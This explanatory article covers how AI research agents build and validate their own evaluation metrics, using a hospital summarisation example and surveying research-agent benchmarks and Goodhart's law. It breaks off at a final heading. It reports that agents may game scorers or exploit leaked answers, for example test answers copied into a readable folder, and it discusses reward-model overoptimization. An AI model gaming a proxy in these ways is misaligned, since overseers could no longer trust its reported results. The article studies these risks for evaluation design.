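# How AI research agents build their own evaluation metrics, and how that skill could be measured

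## What does it mean to construct an evaluation metric?

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns a result into a number or a ranking. Machine-learning researchers use metrics to decide which of two models is better, whether a change helped and when to stop. Sometimes the metric comes with the problem, as in chess, where a program wins or loses. Often a researcher has an aim but no metric for it, and someone has to construct one. That means deciding what to measure, which data to measure it on and whether to believe the number.

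AI systems increasingly do this kind of research themselves. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, running code and reading the results. The harness is the program that gives the model tools, runs its code and organises its attempts. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, notes that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the harness together. A better model or a better harness can therefore raise the score.

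A research agent can try many ideas in a day, and after each one it needs to know whether it helped. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on agents it had assigned to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic judged that the key bottleneck in the field was shifting from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. In its view, the hard part is finding metrics that agents can optimize repeatedly without overfitting, which here means raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure.

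### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a hospital team wants a small language model that summarises patients' notes well enough for doctors to rely on. The team has the notes of several thousand past patients but no labelled summaries, meaning that nobody has written reference summaries for this purpose or marked any summary as good or bad. The team gives the whole job to an agent.

The target is what the researcher ultimately wants to improve, whether or not anyone can measure it directly. Here it is a summary that doctors can rely on. To measure that directly, the hospital would have to let doctors work from the summaries for months and count the resulting mistakes, which is slow and puts patients at risk. So the agent needs a proxy, a metric used in place of a target that is too expensive, slow or vague to measure. The proxy might be the number of words that a generated summary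 has in common with one a doctor wrote, or the fraction of the generated summary's statements that the notes support.

The metric also needs a grader to apply it, which can be a program, an AI model or a person. According to Anthropic's guide, programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they mark down valid answers that do not fit the expected pattern. AI models can grade open-ended text, but their verdicts can vary between runs and need checking against human graders. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. The choice of grader is separate from the choice of metric, since a doctor and an AI model can fill in the same form.

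### What to measure

The hospital's archive holds the discharge summaries that doctors wrote when patients went home, which look like an answer key. The agent could score each generated summary by its similarity to the doctor's. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, examined what such a comparison measures, using 200 real admissions from a research database. They had a language model break the doctors' summaries into 33,522 single facts and check each one against the earlier notes. Only 18.8% of the facts had identifiable support in those notes.

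The other facts may well be true, since doctors add decisions they make at discharge, things the patient told them and their own conclusions. But a model that sees only the notes would match fewer than one in five of the doctor's facts, even if it recovered every supported one. The team could not tell from a low score whether its model had missed something in the notes or had failed to produce something that was never in them.

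Dua and colleagues arrived at 18.8% by counting a fact as supported only if the notes fully stated it. They did not accept clinical plausibility or outside knowledge. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on scoring medical notes, argues against being this strict. A summary can properly change a patient's "burning chest sensation" to "heartburn" or "gastroesophageal reflux disease", but a grader told to look for explicit evidence may mark the change as an error. The paper concludes that the main difficulty is defining correctness, more than choosing an evaluator. A looser definition would raise the 18.8%, but would probably still leave a large gap, because earlier notes often do not record the follow-up plans and medication changes that doctors decide on at discharge.

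Using automatic text-matching to avoid such arguments makes evaluation worse. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, report that the usual metrics correlate poorly with human ratings of medical text. *MedMeta* (2026) is a benchmark in which models write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses. It tested BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts for similarity of meaning, on sound and false conclusions. For the model o4-mini, conclusions based on the proper sources averaged 0.835 and false ones 0.840, a difference well within the margin of error. A summary that reverses a finding shares nearly all its words with one that reports it correctly.

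A more promising proxy needs no answer key. Croxford and colleagues used a form on which doctors rate a summary against the notes for nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and usefulness. Doctors took about ten minutes per summary. An AI model using the same form took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. Its ratings agreed with those of seven human raters at 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement, which is a good result on a small test of 40 summaries. The choice of model mattered. In one example, a different model gave a summary the top mark of 5 for how well it drew its material together, while the doctors' median was 2. The form also records what doctors think of a summary when they read it, which is closer to the hospital's target than word overlap but doesn't establish whether they could safely rely on the summary.

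### Which data to measure it on

A model can do well on the data it learned from by memorising it, so researchers measure its performance on other data. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on as splitting the data, allowing anything on one part, and ranking the models on the other.

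Agents compare many candidate solutions before they submit one, so they need a further division of the data. The validation split is labelled data that the agent holds back from training and uses to compare candidates. The hidden test set is data whose labels the agent never sees, and someone else uses it to score the final submission. Keeping the two apart matters because the agent consults the validation split repeatedly, and its choices gradually come to suit those particular cases.

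In the hospital example no labels exist for any of these parts, so the agent has to obtain them. Suppose it wants to compare 30 versions of its summariser on 200 patients each. At ten minutes a summary, doctors would need 1,000 hours. An AI grader with the speed and price that Croxford and colleagues report would take about 37 hours and cost about $300. The agent might sensibly use the AI grader for the 30 comparisons and have doctors judge only a few dozen summaries, to check that the grader agrees with them. The team could hold back another group of patients and have doctors judge the finished model on those.

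The agent also has to choose which patients to include. According to Croxford and colleagues, about one in five people admitted to hospital arrives with a record as long as *Moby-Dick*, some 206,000 words. Records that long are hard for a small model to process. If the agent drops them without reporting it, perhaps because they crash its code, it will get a cleaner experiment and a higher score, but it will have measured an easier task than the one doctors need done. Putting one of a patient's admissions in the training data and the next in the validation split causes a different problem, because the model has already seen much of what it is supposed to summarise afresh.

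Conventional benchmarks, the shared tests on which researchers compare models, make these choices for the agent in advance. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists the four parts of a benchmark for predictive models: a learning problem that fixes what to predict, a dataset already split in two, a metric and a public leaderboard.

### Whether to believe the number

Suppose the agent reports that 80% of its summaries pass. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the conditions under which such a figure holds beyond the sample. The agent has computed an empirical average, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the model, xᵢ is one of n cases, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the metric. The goal is to estimate the expected value, which is the average over every case that the same source could produce. The empirical average is a sound estimate of it if the evaluation data is independent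 of the model, the cases are drawn independently from a single population, and there are enough of them.

A pass rate of 80% on 40 patients has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level. On 400 patients, the margin is about 4 points. If an agent's score rises from 80% to 83% on 40 patients, the agent has almost no evidence of a real improvement.

Even a precise estimate only establishes how the model does on that metric, with that kind of patient. Concluding that doctors can rely on the model requires further assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka study under the name "construct validity", a term from psychological testing. They propose stating the intended conclusion exactly, listing what would have to be true for the score to support it, gathering evidence for and against each item, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports.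 The hospital's agent could have doctors grade a sample of summaries and check whether they rank them in the same order as the AI grader. It could also take a summary the doctors liked, change "no sign of infection" to "signs of infection", and score it again. If the score barely changes, the metric is no use for this purpose, however many patients the estimate is based on.

It also matters whether the score will be used to compare systems or to judge whether one is good enough. Hardt observes that model rankings have tended to replicate from one dataset to another, at least in image recognition, while absolute scores have not. A ranking is enough to choose between two versions of the summariser. But the hospital's target includes a threshold, and the best of 30 versions may still not be good enough for a doctor to rely on.

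### True quality and the evaluator

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) uses *q* for the true quality of a solution, as an ideal judge would rate it, and *e* for the evaluator, the proxy that the system optimises in place of *q*. In practice nobody can compute *q*. When both are single numbers, the distance between them is |*e* − *q*|. In the hospital example, *q* is how far doctors could rely on the finished model, and *e* might be the AI grader's average rating on the validation split.

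The two differ from the start because *e* is an imperfect measurement, and the search widens the gap. The agent produces many candidates and keeps the one with the highest *e*, which can come top because it is good or because *e* happens to overrate it. If twenty versions of the summariser all have a true quality of 70 out of 100, and the metric's errors are random and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer will show about 75.6 on average. With a hundred versions, it will show about 77.5. Its true quality is still 70 in both cases. Akhbari calls this penalty for selecting by a faulty proxy the "overfitting tax", and likens optimising *e* to minimising the error on training data, with *q* in the role of the test set.

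More patients would shrink random errors of that sort, but not a consistent bias. If the AI grader gives slightly higher scores to long summaries, an agent that keeps whatever scores best will drift towards longer ones, and the score will keep rising even after the summaries become too long for doctors to finish.

Researchers sometimes complain that automated systems lack taste, and Akhbari uses the same notation to distinguish two kinds. Generative taste concerns how novel a system's proposals are before anyone scores them, while evaluative taste concerns the gap between *e* and *q*. An agent uses evaluative taste when it constructs its own metric.

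### Signals that are not one number

*e* doesn't have to be a single number. In *AIRA2*, a paper on a research agent from Meta, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) write that in many research settings reducing the signal to one metric is neither possible nor desirable. A signal can be numeric, qualitative or a composite, as long as it faithfully represents what the researcher is studying. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes scientific tasks that have no correct labels, where scientists judge a result by inspecting it and refining it in rounds. The standard in that study was whether a scientist in the field would trust the agent's solution and use it in place of their own, which is almost what the hospital wants from its summaries.

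Combining several scores into one is a decision about what to measure. Dua and colleagues scored overlap with the doctor's summary separately for facts that the notes support and facts that they do not. Across admissions, the two scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.22 for one model and 0.17 for the other, so an average would hide most of the information in each. A hospital would similarly object to a combined score in which good organisation could offset an invented drug allergy.

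### The question in two parts

So far, people have made most of these decisions for the agents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EvalResearchBench*, looked at recent systems in which AI improves models or programs, and found that humans had always decided what to test, how to score it and how to keep repeated measurement affordable. *Into the Unknown* (2026) similarly observes that benchmarks for research agents grade submissions against a reference point that exists because a person has already done the work. The main alternative is to send AI-written papers to peer review, which *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes as overstretched and partly random.

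This leaves two questions. The first is whether agents still use some of this skill on tasks that supply a grader, for instance when they set up their own validation split. The second is how to test agents that have no grader. The test can't rely on the agent's own score, because that score is what needs checking. The evaluator needs a measurement closer to *q* than anything the agent had, and has to keep it out of the agent's reach. In the hospital example, that could mean a panel of doctors and a set of patients whose notes the agent has never seen.

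## Do tasks that come with a grader skip this skill entirely?

Most tasks that come with a grader skip only part of this skill. Building a metric takes several decisions, and a benchmark's designers can make some or all of them before the agent starts. In the benchmarks below, the designers always choose the target and nearly always choose the metric. The benchmarks differ more in which data the agent uses to compare its candidate solutions and whether it sees a score while it works, so tasks with graders can leave very different amounts of measuring to the agent.

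### A true score on demand

In the most generous setup, the agent can get its real score whenever it asks. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has 90 tasks built from papers in the *Nature* family of journals. The agent gets a description of a scientific problem, the data and four hours, but not the paper's method, and tries to match or beat the paper's best result. During the run, it can send predictions to a separate service that holds the test answers and returns the score on the hidden test set and the distance to the published result. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran 40 of these tasks and note that the agent can request scores as many times as it likes. The four-hour clock stops during scoring.

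The tasks use 81 different primary metrics, so Wang and colleagues convert every score into a relative gap, g = ±(m − m*)/|m*|. The agent's score is m, the published score is m*, and the sign is chosen so that a positive g is an improvement. An agent matches the paper at g ≥ 0 and surpasses it at g > 0.1. In June 2026 the best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, matched the published result on 47.8% of the tasks and surpassed it on 17.8%. In October, Brilliantov and colleagues reported that the model Kimi K3 surpassed the published result on about 27% of their 40 tasks, with eight hours per task instead of four.

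An agent in this position has little reason to build a validation split, because no split could predict the hidden score better than the score the service already reports. It also hardly needs to choose a final submission, because Brilliantov and colleagues count its best score from any point in the run. Its remaining task is mostly to choose a method. When Wang and colleagues sorted unsuccessful runs by cause, they attributed 45.1% to the wrong method and 24.4% to too little time or computing power. They attributed only 3.1% to misunderstanding the task, as one would expect when the description names the metric and the service keeps reporting the score.

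However, an agent that consults a test set after every change is using it as a validation split, and the highest of many scores is partly luck, as with the twenty equally good summarisers. Wang and colleagues recognise that exact feedback could let an agent game the scorer, and they have an AI model check each run for shortcuts afterwards. When they reviewed the tasks most at risk, they found that frequent submission was overwhelmingly honest iteration. But honest iteration also favours lucky candidates, so a narrow win over a published result is weaker evidence here than the same margin would be on data the agent had never queried.

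Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built *ResearchGym* from five papers that major AI conferences had singled out in 2025. They removed each paper's own method from its code but left the datasets, the evaluation scripts and the simpler methods it had been compared against. The agent can run the grader during its attempt. In a task on preparing materials-science text for language models, it also gets a results table with blanks for its own method. The agent therefore doesn't have to decide what to measure or on which data. An agent running GPT-5 still beat the supplied methods in only 1 of 15 runs, so the lack of a metric did not cause its failures.

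A rubric can define success in even more detail than a scoring script. PaperBench, from 2025, has agents rebuild 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and Wang and colleagues say the papers' authors informed its rubrics. According to *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026), those rubrics have 8,316 entries, more than 400 per paper. An agent may have to write its own scoring code on such a task, but even if it never sees the rubric, it works from a paper that reports what its authors measured.

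### A proxy now and the real metric later

Researchers who train large models seldom get their true score on demand, because the training run needed to get it can take a day. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces that situation. It gives the agent a research repository, a starting model and four hours on one graphics processor (GPU) to improve the repository's training algorithm. During those hours, the agent can check its ideas any number of times against a proxy metric that takes little compute. When the time is up, the evaluators run its code from scratch for up to twelve hours and score the resulting model on a metric that the agent could not compute.

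In the notation of the previous section, the designers have supplied *e* and withheld a much closer approximation of *q*. The agent still has to decide how far to trust the proxy it has, though it doesn't have to invent one. A change that speeds up the first ten minutes of training may not improve the result after twelve hours, and the agent gets no chance to find out. It could run longer tests of its own, but then it would have time to try fewer ideas.

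Chi and colleagues acknowledge that on some tasks the proxy uses data from the same corpus as the final evaluation, because running the full evaluation as a proxy would have taken longer than the four hours allowed. The agent may therefore have seen cases that later count towards its score. The design still prevents the agent from scoring candidates on the final metric and then picking the best one.

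### A named metric and hidden labels

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) leaves much more to the agent. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Each competition's organisers had already chosen the metric. The agent gets the competition's description, labelled training data and test cases without labels, and has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. It can use a tool any number of times to check whether the file is valid, but the tool never gives a score.

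This is stricter than Kaggle, where competitors can often submit up to five times a day and see a score on a public leaderboard. (Chan and colleagues compare agents with the final, private leaderboard because they found that people's submissions sometimes overfit to the public one.) To test whether an idea helped, an MLE-bench agent has to hold back some labelled data, write code that computes the competition's metric on it, and use the results to choose what to submit.

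In AIRS-Bench, by Lupidi and colleagues, the agent gets slightly more help. Each of the 20 tasks specifies a problem, a dataset and a metric taken from a recent paper, and the agent receives the scoring script, so it doesn't have to write the metric's code or risk misreading the metric's definition. But the script needs labels, and the designers remove them from the agent's copy of the test set, so the agent can use the script only on labelled data that it has held back itself.

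Suppose somebody had turned the hospital's problem into a task of this kind. The agent would receive a few thousand patient records with reference summaries, the name of a metric and more records to summarise. It would still have to decide which patients to hold back, keep each patient's admissions on the same side of the split and pick one of its 30 versions to submit. But it would have no reason to ask whether similarity to a doctor's discharge summary was worth measuring, and failing to ask that was the mistake that could have ruined the project.

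Scores on these benchmarks go out of date quickly. In 2024, the best set-up Chan and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1-preview in a harness built for Kaggle competitions, reached medal standard in 16.9% of competitions. In October 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues reported 62.5% for GLM 5.2, working in a single long session on 30 of the competitions with a more powerful GPU. The AIRS-Bench results appeared in February 2026 but come from older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which beat the best published result on four of the 20 tasks.

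### Research judgement with the score supplied

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) might seem to be an exception to this pattern, because it tests research judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn, who had both worked on MLE-bench, wanted to measure how well a model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, separately from how well it codes. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second AI model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The eight tasks include choosing training data, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences.

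Jaffe and Sherburn measure success by the computing time that experiments use. If an expert needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less computing time than the best expert attempt to reach the same score on these tasks.

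All eight tasks still supply the measure of success. The model receives a validation set from the same source as the test set, and each submission gets a validation score, usually within ten minutes and with little noise. The final result is the score on the test set, which the model never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn publish an example task, not one of the eight, in which the agent has to choose 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text in nine languages for training a small language model. The instructions define the score as the trained model's average prediction error per token, with every language counting equally. The available text contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and 12 million of Zulu, so weighting the languages equally is a substantial decision about what the trained model is for, and the agent doesn't get to make it. A company with mostly Mandarin-speaking customers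 would have decided differently.

TasteVal keeps the gap between *e* and *q* small by drawing the validation and test data from the same source, so its main results provide little evidence about evaluative taste. Jaffe and Sherburn list this clean signal as one reason their multipliers may overstate what models can do in real research.

An agent that is given a grader still has to decide whether to trust a score. Two equally good solutions will score slightly differently by chance, and the size of that difference is the noise floor. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured the noise floor in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Measuring it requires repeating an experiment with a different random seed, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did. So tasks that come with a grader still require a little of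 this skill, and the models did worse than the experts at that part.

### What happened when the designers withheld the metric

Jaffe and Sherburn also made versions of four tasks without the metric. They removed the validation set and scores, and rewrote the instructions to mention a held-out score without explaining how it works. Two models attempted these versions six times per task. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, so it went from needing slightly less computing time than the best expert to needing nearly twice as much. The older Claude Opus 4.5's multiplier fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

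Losing the metric roughly halved both models' efficiency, but four tasks are too few to be sure. For Opus 5.0, the 95% interval runs from 19% to 104% of its normal multiplier, which just includes no loss. The comparison with people also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts always had the metric.

The models' behavior is more informative than the averages. In almost every run, both models built their own evaluation sets. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the test scores poorly. The language example suggests how this can happen. Its training pool is raw web text, full of cookie notices and spam, while its test sets contain filtered, high-quality text. An evaluation set drawn from that pool would reward a model for predicting cookie notices.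 To avoid this, an agent has to consider what the hidden data probably looks like, which is part of constructing a metric.

This is still a milder test than having no metric, as in open-ended research trials. A person had chosen a fixed score, and the instructions gave the models some basis for guessing it.

### What each design leaves to the agent

The table runs from the designs that leave the agent least to measure to those that leave it most.

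| Benchmark | Who chose the target and metric | Data the agent gets | When it sees a score | What it still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatureBench, Wang and colleagues | The paper's authors; the designers picked one main metric per test | The paper's data, without test answers | Hidden-test score at any time | Whether a gain is more than luck |
| ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues | The paper's authors | The paper's datasets and evaluation scripts | The grader's score at any time | Whether a gain is more than luck |
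| TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn | The designers | Training and validation sets | Validation score for each submission; test score never | Whether a gain is more than luck; what to submit |
| AI4AI-Bench, Chi and colleagues | The designers, who also supplied the proxy | A repository and a starting model | Proxy at any time; final metric never | How far to trust the proxy; what to submit |
| AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues | The designers, from a published paper | Labelled training data, unlabelled test data, scoring script | When it runs the script on its own labelled data | Validation split; what to submit |
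| MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues | The competition's organisers | Labelled training data, unlabelled test data | Only when it scores its own held-back data | Validation split; scoring code; what to submit |
| TasteVal without the metric, Jaffe and Sherburn | The designers, who did not disclose the metric | Training data | Only from evaluations it builds itself | What to measure; evaluation data; scoring code; what to submit |

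Supplying a grader therefore removes different parts of the skill in different designs. On MLE-bench, the agent never chooses a metric but does nearly all of the later steps. On NatureBench, it does almost none of those steps. The agent has to work out what to measure only in the last row, and even there it is trying to recover somebody else's answer, so no row lets the agent choose the target itself.

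### Why designers supply graders

The usual reason for supplying a grader is objectivity. Garikaparthi and colleagues argue that agents can win over AI judges with superficial novelty, and that the judges' verdicts correlate poorly with how ideas turn out when tried. Wang and colleagues accepted a paper only if a program could compute its metric with the same result every time and no human judgement. When Anthropic built a test of how well models judge research proposals, it had to treat human judgement as the correct answer for the tasks that are hardest to verify, and people often disagreed. It therefore looked for cases on which they agreed, which presumably leaves out many of the difficult ones.

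A common metric also lets researchers compare agents with people. MLE-bench takes its human results from Kaggle's leaderboards. RE-Bench, which the evaluation organisation METR published in 2024, has seven hand-built tasks with 71 human attempts, according to the comparison by Lupidi and colleagues. Human attempts are expensive. An expert run on TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, against $282 for Claude Opus 5.5. If each expert and each model had chosen a different metric, Jaffe and Sherburn could not have compared their scores directly and would have needed another measurement to tell who did better.

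Benchmark designers also have reason to supply a grader because expert judging is expensive. One full evaluation on MLE-bench, with three attempts at each of 75 competitions and 24 hours per attempt, takes 5,400 hours of GPU time before anyone looks at the results. Designers who also had to pay experts to judge all 225 submissions would test fewer models, less often. Chi and colleagues also expect people to train agents on benchmarks like theirs, and designed a finely graded score because a pass or fail gives a learning agent too little information. An agent trained mainly on such tasks would get a lot of practice at raising a score but very little at choosing one.

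Graders save labour for the agent and for whoever runs the test, but somebody still has to build them. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of their tasks took about 30 hours to design and implement. Garikaparthi and colleagues call reliable grading the main bottleneck in adding tasks to ResearchGym. Even careful designers make mistakes. Brilliantov and colleagues had to repair four MLE-bench competitions for their comparison with other published harnesses. One lacked data that the agent needed, and the other three had leakage, meaning that the agent could get information about the answers that it would not have in real use. In a competition on finding structures in kidney images, the preparation script had copied the answers into a test folder that the agent could read.

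### What a high score shows

A high score on NatureBench or ResearchGym is good evidence that an agent can find a method that does well on a given metric. It is very weak evidence that the agent could have chosen the metric itself, because the tasks provide one. An agent that fails these tasks may have chosen a poor method but still be able to design a sound evaluation.

How designers select tasks limits the conclusion further. Wang and colleagues began with about 2,500 research articles and kept some 200 that had a suitable task, an automatic metric and complete public data. They acknowledge that when a task covers only part of its paper, the missing part is usually one that a program could not score. Benchmarks built this way contain problems that were already easy to measure, so success on them doesn't guarantee success on problems like the hospital's, where measurement was most of the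 difficulty.

Beating the published number doesn't always mean doing better science, either. Some of the papers behind NatureBench describe methods that serve several aims and report a metric for each, but the benchmark ranks agents on one main metric per test. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can exceed the published value by optimising that metric directly and ignoring the method's other aims. The agent has then done what the task required, but its score doesn't show whether the original researchers would want to use the result.

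MLE-bench supports a somewhat stronger conclusion. If an agent wins medals in most competitions without seeing a test score, either it can usually tell its better candidates from its worse ones or nearly all of its candidates are good. The medal rate alone cannot show which is true. Evaluators can find out by scoring every candidate on the hidden test set after the run and comparing the best one with the one the agent submitted, as Brilliantov and colleagues do.

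## How do researchers choose a proxy, and do agents choose well?

A good proxy tracks the target, so that a higher score usually means a better result. It is sensitive enough to separate candidates that differ in quality, and quick enough to run after every change. It also has to keep tracking the target once someone starts using it to choose candidates. This requirement is the hardest to check in advance, because researchers usually test a proxy on candidates that haven't yet been optimised against it.

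### Tracking the target

Researchers usually check a proxy by scoring a sample of cases with both the proxy and a measure closer to the target, and seeing whether the two agree. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that agreement isn't enough to establish construct validity, and that a measure should also differ from measures of other things. The hospital's AI grader might give ratings that correlate well with the doctors' but depend mainly on length, if the doctors happened to prefer the longer summaries in the sample. The agent could check for this by comparing ratings among summaries of equal length.

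The answer also depends on which reference the agent uses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compared two AI judges from different model families, either of which could have served as the standard of quality. The correlation between their rankings of the answers was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so on those prompts a proxy that agreed with one judge would tend to disagree with the other. This is a reason for the hospital to have doctors, rather than a second AI model, check the AI grader.

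Even a proxy that predicts the target well can fail when someone acts on it. In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as a stroke. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did, in patients whose extra beats had already responded to the drugs. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

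Extra heartbeats did predict death, so this proxy would have passed a correlation test. But the drugs could also trigger dangerous heart rhythms, which a count of extra beats did not capture. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard, under which a proxy must capture the treatment's whole effect on the real outcome. Blood pressure comes much closer to meeting that standard, since trials of many different drugs have found that lowering it prevents strokes.

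The hospital's agent could make the same mistake with length. If careful doctors write longer summaries, length will predict quality in the archive, but telling a model to write more would mostly produce padding. To apply something like Prentice's standard, the agent would make several changes to its summariser and ask doctors whether the changes that raised the proxy also improved the summaries.

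### Sensitivity and cost

A proxy can measure the right thing too coarsely to be useful. AI4AI-Bench gives agents a fast proxy and withholds the final metric. In one of its tasks, the agent trains a model to predict which of two answers people prefer. The final metric uses 2,985 pairs of answers, while the agent can test itself on 512. At an accuracy near 75%, a score on 512 pairs has a margin of error of about 3.8 percentage points. The original code scored 74.9 on the final metric, and 24 of the 29 submissions that Chi and colleagues evaluated scored within 3.8 points of it. Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise than this margin suggests, but the proxy was still better suited to detecting very bad submissions than to ranking good ones.

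Evaluation time limits how many ideas an agent can compare. In another task, agents are given 72 image-recognition models and must find the best way to average their weights into a single model. Evaluating one combination took about 190 seconds, which allows about 75 evaluations in four hours. One agent rearranged the computation so that each evaluation took 0.38 seconds, which allows nearly 38,000 in the same time. It then compared five methods on the proxy's 2,000 images. The two best scored 0.7025 and 0.7020, a difference of one image, and the agent treated them as tied.

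The same agent tried another shortcut, combining the models' predictions instead of their weights, and recorded that this did not rank the candidates reliably. The agent had checked a proxy against a better measurement and rejected it, as a careful researcher would.

### What selection does to a proxy

A simple model shows how much a high proxy score is worth. Suppose that P = T + E, where P is the proxy, T is the target and E is an error unrelated to the target, and that T and E are both normally distributed. Write σ_T and σ_E for their standard deviations, which measure how widely they vary from one candidate to another. The correlation between proxy and target is then

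ρ = σ_T / √(σ_T² + σ_E²).

A candidate that scores z standard deviations above average on the proxy has an expected target value ρz standard deviations above average. This is because the target contributes a share ρ² of the proxy's variance, so on average only that share of a candidate's lead on the proxy comes from the target. The lead on the proxy is z√(σ_T² + σ_E²), and multiplying it by ρ² gives an expected lead of ρzσ_T on the target.

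A candidate at z = 2 on the proxy is in roughly the top 2%. If the proxy's correlation with the target is 0.9, the candidate's expected target value is 1.8 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.5, the expected value is only 1.0 above. The risk that the candidate is worse than average changes even more, from almost zero at 0.9 to about one in eight at 0.5.

The correlation also depends on the candidates, and it falls as they improve. Suppose the true quality of the hospital's early summarisers has a standard deviation of 10 points and the proxy's error has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, which makes ρ about 0.9. The agent discards the bad versions and refines the good ones until the standard deviation in true quality is only 5 points. The grader and its errors are unchanged, but ρ is now 5/√(5² + 4.8²), or about 0.72. If the spread halves again, ρ falls to about 0.46.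 The expected gain from picking a candidate at z = 2 is 18 points in the first round, 7 in the second and just over 2 in the third. If all the candidates are equally good, ρ is zero and the winner leads only by luck, as with the twenty equal summarisers in the first section.

Psychologists call this range restriction, and it explains why an admissions test can predict little about the students who got in. For the same reason, a proxy's correlation with the target at the start of a project overstates how well the proxy will work near the end. Researchers can compensate by measuring more carefully as the candidates converge, for example by using the AI grader on early versions and doctors on the finalists.

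A cheaper remedy is to average several AI graders, but this helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. In the second round above, four independent graders would halve the error and bring ρ back to about 0.9. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* estimated that a panel of four AI judges was worth only about 1.5 independent ones, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. A panel like that would bring ρ back only to about 0.79.

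### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. The usual modern version is that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes four ways this happens, which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

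The calculation above illustrates regressional Goodhart, in which the best scorer does worse on the target than its score suggests because the proxy correlates imperfectly with the target. A basketball team that recruits on height alone will get tall players, but not the best ones. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest mechanism, because a researcher who knows ρ can discount the score. The heart drugs illustrate causal Goodhart, in which the proxy and target are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the target as expected. In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the proxy.

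Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relation that holds among ordinary candidates breaks down among extreme ones. *Embedded Agency* notes that it is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp. A likely case is an AI4AI-Bench task on training an image generator, where the final metric is an aesthetic score that an AI model assigns. The original code scored 5.84 and the best submission 17.7. Black and colleagues' 2023 paper, which introduced the training method, used a scoring model fitted to human ratings between 1 and 10. The benchmark probably uses the same model, in which case 17.7 is higher than any rating a person could have given. The submission did what the task asked, but its score is poor evidence that people would find its pictures three times as beautiful.

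*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which researchers optimised language models against a reward model, a learned proxy for human preferences, and used a separate "gold" reward model in place of the humans. Beyond a certain point, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. Imperfect correlation alone does not explain this, because the paper also shows that under the same model of target plus independent error, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected target.

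The kind of error partly explains when this happens. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats a proxy as a goal plus an independent discrepancy, and one of its examples is citation counts as a proxy for scientific impact. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption and found that the nature of the effect did not change as long as very large discrepancies were extremely rare. When large discrepancies were more common, they could construct a case in which over-optimising the proxy did harm.

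Suppose one summary style in a thousand triggers a fault in the hospital's AI grader that adds 50 points. An agent that tries 30 styles has a 3% chance of hitting the fault, and a test of the grader on a few dozen summaries would probably miss it. An agent that tries 3,000 styles has a 95% chance of hitting it, and a style that does will probably get the top score. So a proxy that has worked well for human researchers for years may not be safe to give to an agent that tries a hundred times as many candidates.

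### Agents with a proxy they could not fully trust

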